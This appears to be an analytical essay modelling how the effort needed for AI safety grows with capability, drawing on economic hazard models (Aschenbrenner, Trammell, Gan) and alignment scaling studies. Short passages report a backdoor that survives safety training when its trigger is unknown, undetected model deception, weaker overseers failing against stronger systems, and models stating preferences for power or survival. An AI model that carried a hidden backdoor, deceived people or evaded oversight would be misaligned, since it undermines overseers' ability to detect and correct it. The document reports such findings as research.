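Maintaining a research stock of 40 units costs about $1.8 million a year, and maintaining 80 units costs about $18.5 million. Doubling the stock raises the annual cost about tenfold because returns to each year's spending diminish steeply.

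If all spending stopped, the ratio of research to requirement would halve in about 23 years, whether the stock of research shrank by 3% a year or the requirement grew by 3% a year. The two cases differ if spending continues. With depreciation, $100 million a year eventually sustains a constant stock of 133 units. If research instead lasts forever, the same spending adds about 4 units a year while the requirement grows exponentially. For a field that starts with no research, the ratio then peaks after 33 years and falls towards zero.

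Depreciation also gives funders a reason to wait, because research done late has less time to lose value, whereas a growing requirement reduces the value of early and late work equally. If developers paused, the requirement would stop growing, but the research stock in Cook and Corlouer's model would keep shrinking. A funder who uses depreciation to represent AI progress will therefore undervalue a pause.

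### A simple extension

None of the published models contains the following extension, which is new here and deliberately simple:

D = D₀ × C^β

C is the capability of the most advanced AI relative to today's, and D₀ is the effort that today's capability requires. The exponent β sets how fast the requirement grows. If β is 0, it stays fixed. If β is 1, tenfold capability needs tenfold effort, and if β is 2, it needs a hundredfold. A negative β means that stronger systems are easier to make safe. The chance of success becomes:

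P(D₀ × C^β ≤ E) = F(E ÷ C^β)

A tenfold rise in required effort thus lowers the chance of success as much as losing nine-tenths of the work done. The next table applies this rise to the earlier example, in which the world has spent $1 billion and has a 20% chance of having done enough. Slopes are in percentage points per extra $1 billion.

| Curve | Success before | Success after | Slope before | Slope after |
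|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 20% | 0% | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Log-normal, σ = 2.3 | 20% | 3.3% | 12.2 | 3.2 |
| Exponential | 20% | 2.2% | 17.9 | 2.2 |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 20% | 0.08% | 28.0 | 0.28 |

Raising the whole difficulty distribution tenfold reduces the slope about 4-fold on the wide log-normal curve, 8-fold on the exponential curve and 100-fold on the narrow log-normal curve, but doesn't change it on the log-uniform curve. A donor's extra 10% now covers difficulties that were just above $0.1 billion before the rise, rather than those that were just above $1 billion. The log-uniform distribution gives both ranges the same probability, while the narrow log-normal distribution gives the lower range almost none.

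The log-uniform slope still applies only because the lower bound is now exactly $1 billion. If the requirement rose twentyfold, the lower bound would be $2 billion, and spending another $0.1 billion would achieve nothing.

The rise also reverses the order of the curves. Before it, the donor's money is worth most on the narrow log-normal curve and least on the log-uniform one. Afterwards it is worth most on the log-uniform curve, and the gap between the highest and lowest values grows from threefold to about 31-fold. Published figures would diverge in the same way. Cotton-Barratt's illustration of 11 basis points per billion dollars would stay at 11 if both of his bounds rose tenfold, while Jones's figure of 0.001 would fall to 0.0001.

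A higher requirement can also make additional spending more valuable. If the world had already spent $100 billion, the tenfold rise would increase the slope of the narrow log-normal curve from 0.0003 to 0.14 percentage points per billion, because it would no longer be almost certain that the problem was solved.

Uncertainty about β raises the value of additional work when success looks unlikely. Suppose capability rises tenfold and a modeller's beliefs about β follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. On the narrow log-normal curve, the chance of success is 2%, compared with 0.08% for a modeller who is sure that β is 1. The slope is 3.1 instead of 0.28, so the uncertain modeller should value another dollar about eleven times as highly.

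The size of β depends on the unit of effort. In the research-only version of Cook and Corlouer's model, producing twice as much research in the same period costs ten times as much money, so β is 3.3 times as large when effort is measured in dollars as when it is measured in units of research.

The extension can also represent one way safety spending could backfire. Cook and Corlouer mention that heavy spending on AI risk could draw attention to AI and speed up investment in capabilities. If 1% more safety effort raises capability by η%, required effort rises by about βη%, so the ratio of effort to requirement rises by only about (1 − βη)%. When η exceeds 1/β, safety spending lowers the chance of success.

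### Aschenbrenner's hazard function

Economists have built this kind of growth into models of the whole economy. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, gives the hazard rate, the chance of an existential catastrophe per year, as:

hazard = constant × consumption^ε ÷ safety^b

Consumption and safety are totals for the whole world, and b here is the paper's β. The hazard stays constant only if safety grows in proportion to consumption^(ε/b), so ε/b corresponds to β in the simple extension. Aschenbrenner's simulation uses ε = 0.4 and b = 0.3, so ε/b is about 1.33. At that value, safety has to grow about 22-fold if consumption grows tenfold.

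A steady hazard isn't enough for long-run survival, because even a small yearly risk eventually makes catastrophe almost certain. The hazard has to fall towards zero quickly enough that the total risk over all future years stays finite. If society always devotes the same share of its resources to safety, this requires ε < b. If society shifts resources to safety as it grows richer, it can survive with ε > b on two conditions:

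- γ > 1, where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer
- (ε − b) ÷ b < r, where r is the long-run growth in output per person that research sustains for each 1% of population growth

Aschenbrenner uses a range of 0.5 to 2 for r, which puts the upper limit on ε/b between 1.5 and 3. Above that limit, catastrophe is certain no matter how much anyone spends, and safety work can only postpone it.

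The later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, replaces consumption with the level of technology, A:

hazard = constant × A^a × x^b

Here x is the share of potential consumption that people consume, and they give up the rest for safety. The model assumes b > a > 0 and b > 1. If b were no larger than a, the hazard would not fall even if every gain from growth went into safety, and only a collapse in consumption could lower it. When b > a and society chooses x optimally, long-run survival is possible only if γ > 1.

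Their simulation sets a = 1, b = 2 and γ = 1.5. With these exponents, a society that starts with no safety spending and becomes ten times as productive must give up 68% of its potential consumption to keep the hazard from rising, though it still consumes three times as much as before. In the simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today, rises for roughly another 25 years and then falls, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely.

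The simulation implies a very low return on safety spending now. If world consumption is about $100 trillion, the first $1 billion removes about 0.0002 basis points of a year's risk from all causes, and the optimal policy is to spend nothing yet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this delay unrealistic. A different curve near zero spending would make early safety work worthwhile without changing their long-run results.

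*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies Aschenbrenner's approach to an economy run by transformative AI but replaces the power law with two slower-growing functions. In one, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each tenfold increase in consumption adds the same amount of risk. In the other, consumption can raise the hazard only up to a limit. Both still produce what the paper calls sharp warnings about existential risk.

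### Should AI development slow down?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Faster growth shortens the time people spend with dangerous technology and makes them rich enough to pay for safety sooner.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the last stage of AI development, which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The monthly hazard is:

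hazard = (danger of the current system + danger of advancing further) × e^(−S)

S is safety knowledge, which builds up month by month. At full speed, this stage takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan's parameters imply that the danger of each further step, before accounting for safety knowledge, rises about 42-fold over those 18 months. The safety knowledge gained in that time reduces the danger only about fivefold.

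Extra safety effort therefore reduces risk less than slowing down does. Raising every company's safety share of computing power from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. A common rule that stretches the stage to 69 months lowers that chance to 4%.

Gan's calibration and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model differ mostly in what produces safety. Gan's calibration uses months of research, which a slowdown provides, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model uses wealth, which a slowdown delays. Gan's assumption seems to fit technical alignment research better, at least over a period as short as 18 months.

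*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance in capability while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, regardless of spending. Risk begins when the more capable firm passes the threshold and grows with that firm's distance above it, so each additional unit of capability takes one more unit of safety to offset. Faster safety progress makes it easier for the firms to hold back voluntarily, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can advance. A donor therefore can't rely on safety research alone to get companies to slow down.

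### Evidence on how fast the requirement grows

Aschenbrenner's evidence that ε exceeds b is that technological risk seems to have grown over the past century even though the share of output spent on safety probably didn't fall. This would put the equivalent of β above 1, but the evidence covers nuclear weapons and climate change as well as AI, and Aschenbrenner found no good data on safety spending.

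*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measures something much closer to β. It defines the "alignment burden" as the resources a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target, and fits that burden to a power of model size. The exponents in this table are for computing power.

| What the training corrects | Models tested | Exponent | Burden for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
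| Vulnerability to adversarial attacks | Text classifiers with up to 2.6 billion parameters | 0.60 | 4.0 times |
| False answers | Language models with 0.5–72 billion parameters | −0.05 | 0.9 times |
| Stated preferences for power, wealth or survival | Same | 0.48 | 3.0 times |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | Same | 0.89, very uncertain | 7.8 times |

The 95% interval for the first exponent is 0.42 to 0.78. If the effort required for safety as a whole rose with model size according to that exponent, a tenfold larger model would lower the chance of success in the common example from 20% to 8% on the log-uniform curve and to 1.3% on the narrow log-normal curve. If total safety effort grew 25% a year and model size grew fourfold a year, as computing power does in Gan's calibration, the chance of success on the log-uniform curve would reach zero in under four years.

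Canale makes no claim about frontier models, and the exponents are poor estimates of β for two other reasons. First, they measure the computing power needed to apply a known correction to an existing model, while D also includes the research that finds the correction. Second, if the burdens of different risks add up, the risk with the largest exponent eventually makes up most of the total, so tests on small models underestimate growth at larger sizes.

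In Canale's most worrying result, a planted backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger, disappeared after 128–256 training examples if the trainer knew the trigger. If the trainer didn't know it, the backdoor survived safety training at four of the five model sizes. This result has no scaling exponent, but the required effort may depend less on model size than on whether researchers know what to look for.

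Other findings are mixed on whether required effort rises with capability. Canale's literature review includes an experiment in which undetected deception fell from 34% in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tests whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones in four games. When the stronger system leads by 400 points on the Elo scale, used for chess ratings, oversight succeeds 52% of the time in a debate game and 9–14% in the other three. The rates are lower for even stronger systems. These results suggest a positive β if overseers fall behind, but they don't show how much extra work would restore the success rate.

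β may also depend on design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that misalignment becomes both more likely and more severe as systems become more capable, partly because more capable systems are better at deceiving people. It proposes "Scientist AI", a design meant to become safer as its capability and computing power increase. If that worked, β would be negative.

### When AI does the safety research

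AI progress could also make safety work cheaper. Suppose a dollar spent when capability is C buys C^θ times as much research as a dollar today. The gain applies only to new work. In the common example, after a tenfold rise in capability with β = 1, the world must spend another $9 billion to regain its 20% chance of success if AI provides no help. With θ = 0.5 it must spend $2.8 billion. With θ = 1, where AI assistance grows as fast as the requirement, it must still spend $0.9 billion, nearly as much as it has already spent. Assistance also gives donors a reason to save money for later, which a rising requirement alone does not.

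Cook and Corlouer suggest representing AI assistance by letting research become cheaper over time, as an alternative to high returns during the fire alarm. Gan's equations let the productivity of safety research vary with capability, but the calibration holds it constant while capability research becomes ten times as productive.

If safety research in Gan's model sped up as much as capability research, the chance of catastrophe at full speed would fall from 75% to about 41%. Giving safety five times as much computing power would reduce it by less.

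*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that automating AI research could increase both the need for oversight and people's capacity to provide it, so the gap between needed and achieved oversight could widen or narrow. Companies may leave some of that capacity unused because of cost or negligence.

Gan's model stops counting risk once AI surpasses human scientists in every field. One reason is that such an AI, if still under control, can help align its successors. This assumes that AI assistance keeps up with the effort alignment requires from then on. If it doesn't, the 4% chance of catastrophe under a common rule leaves out the risk from every later system.
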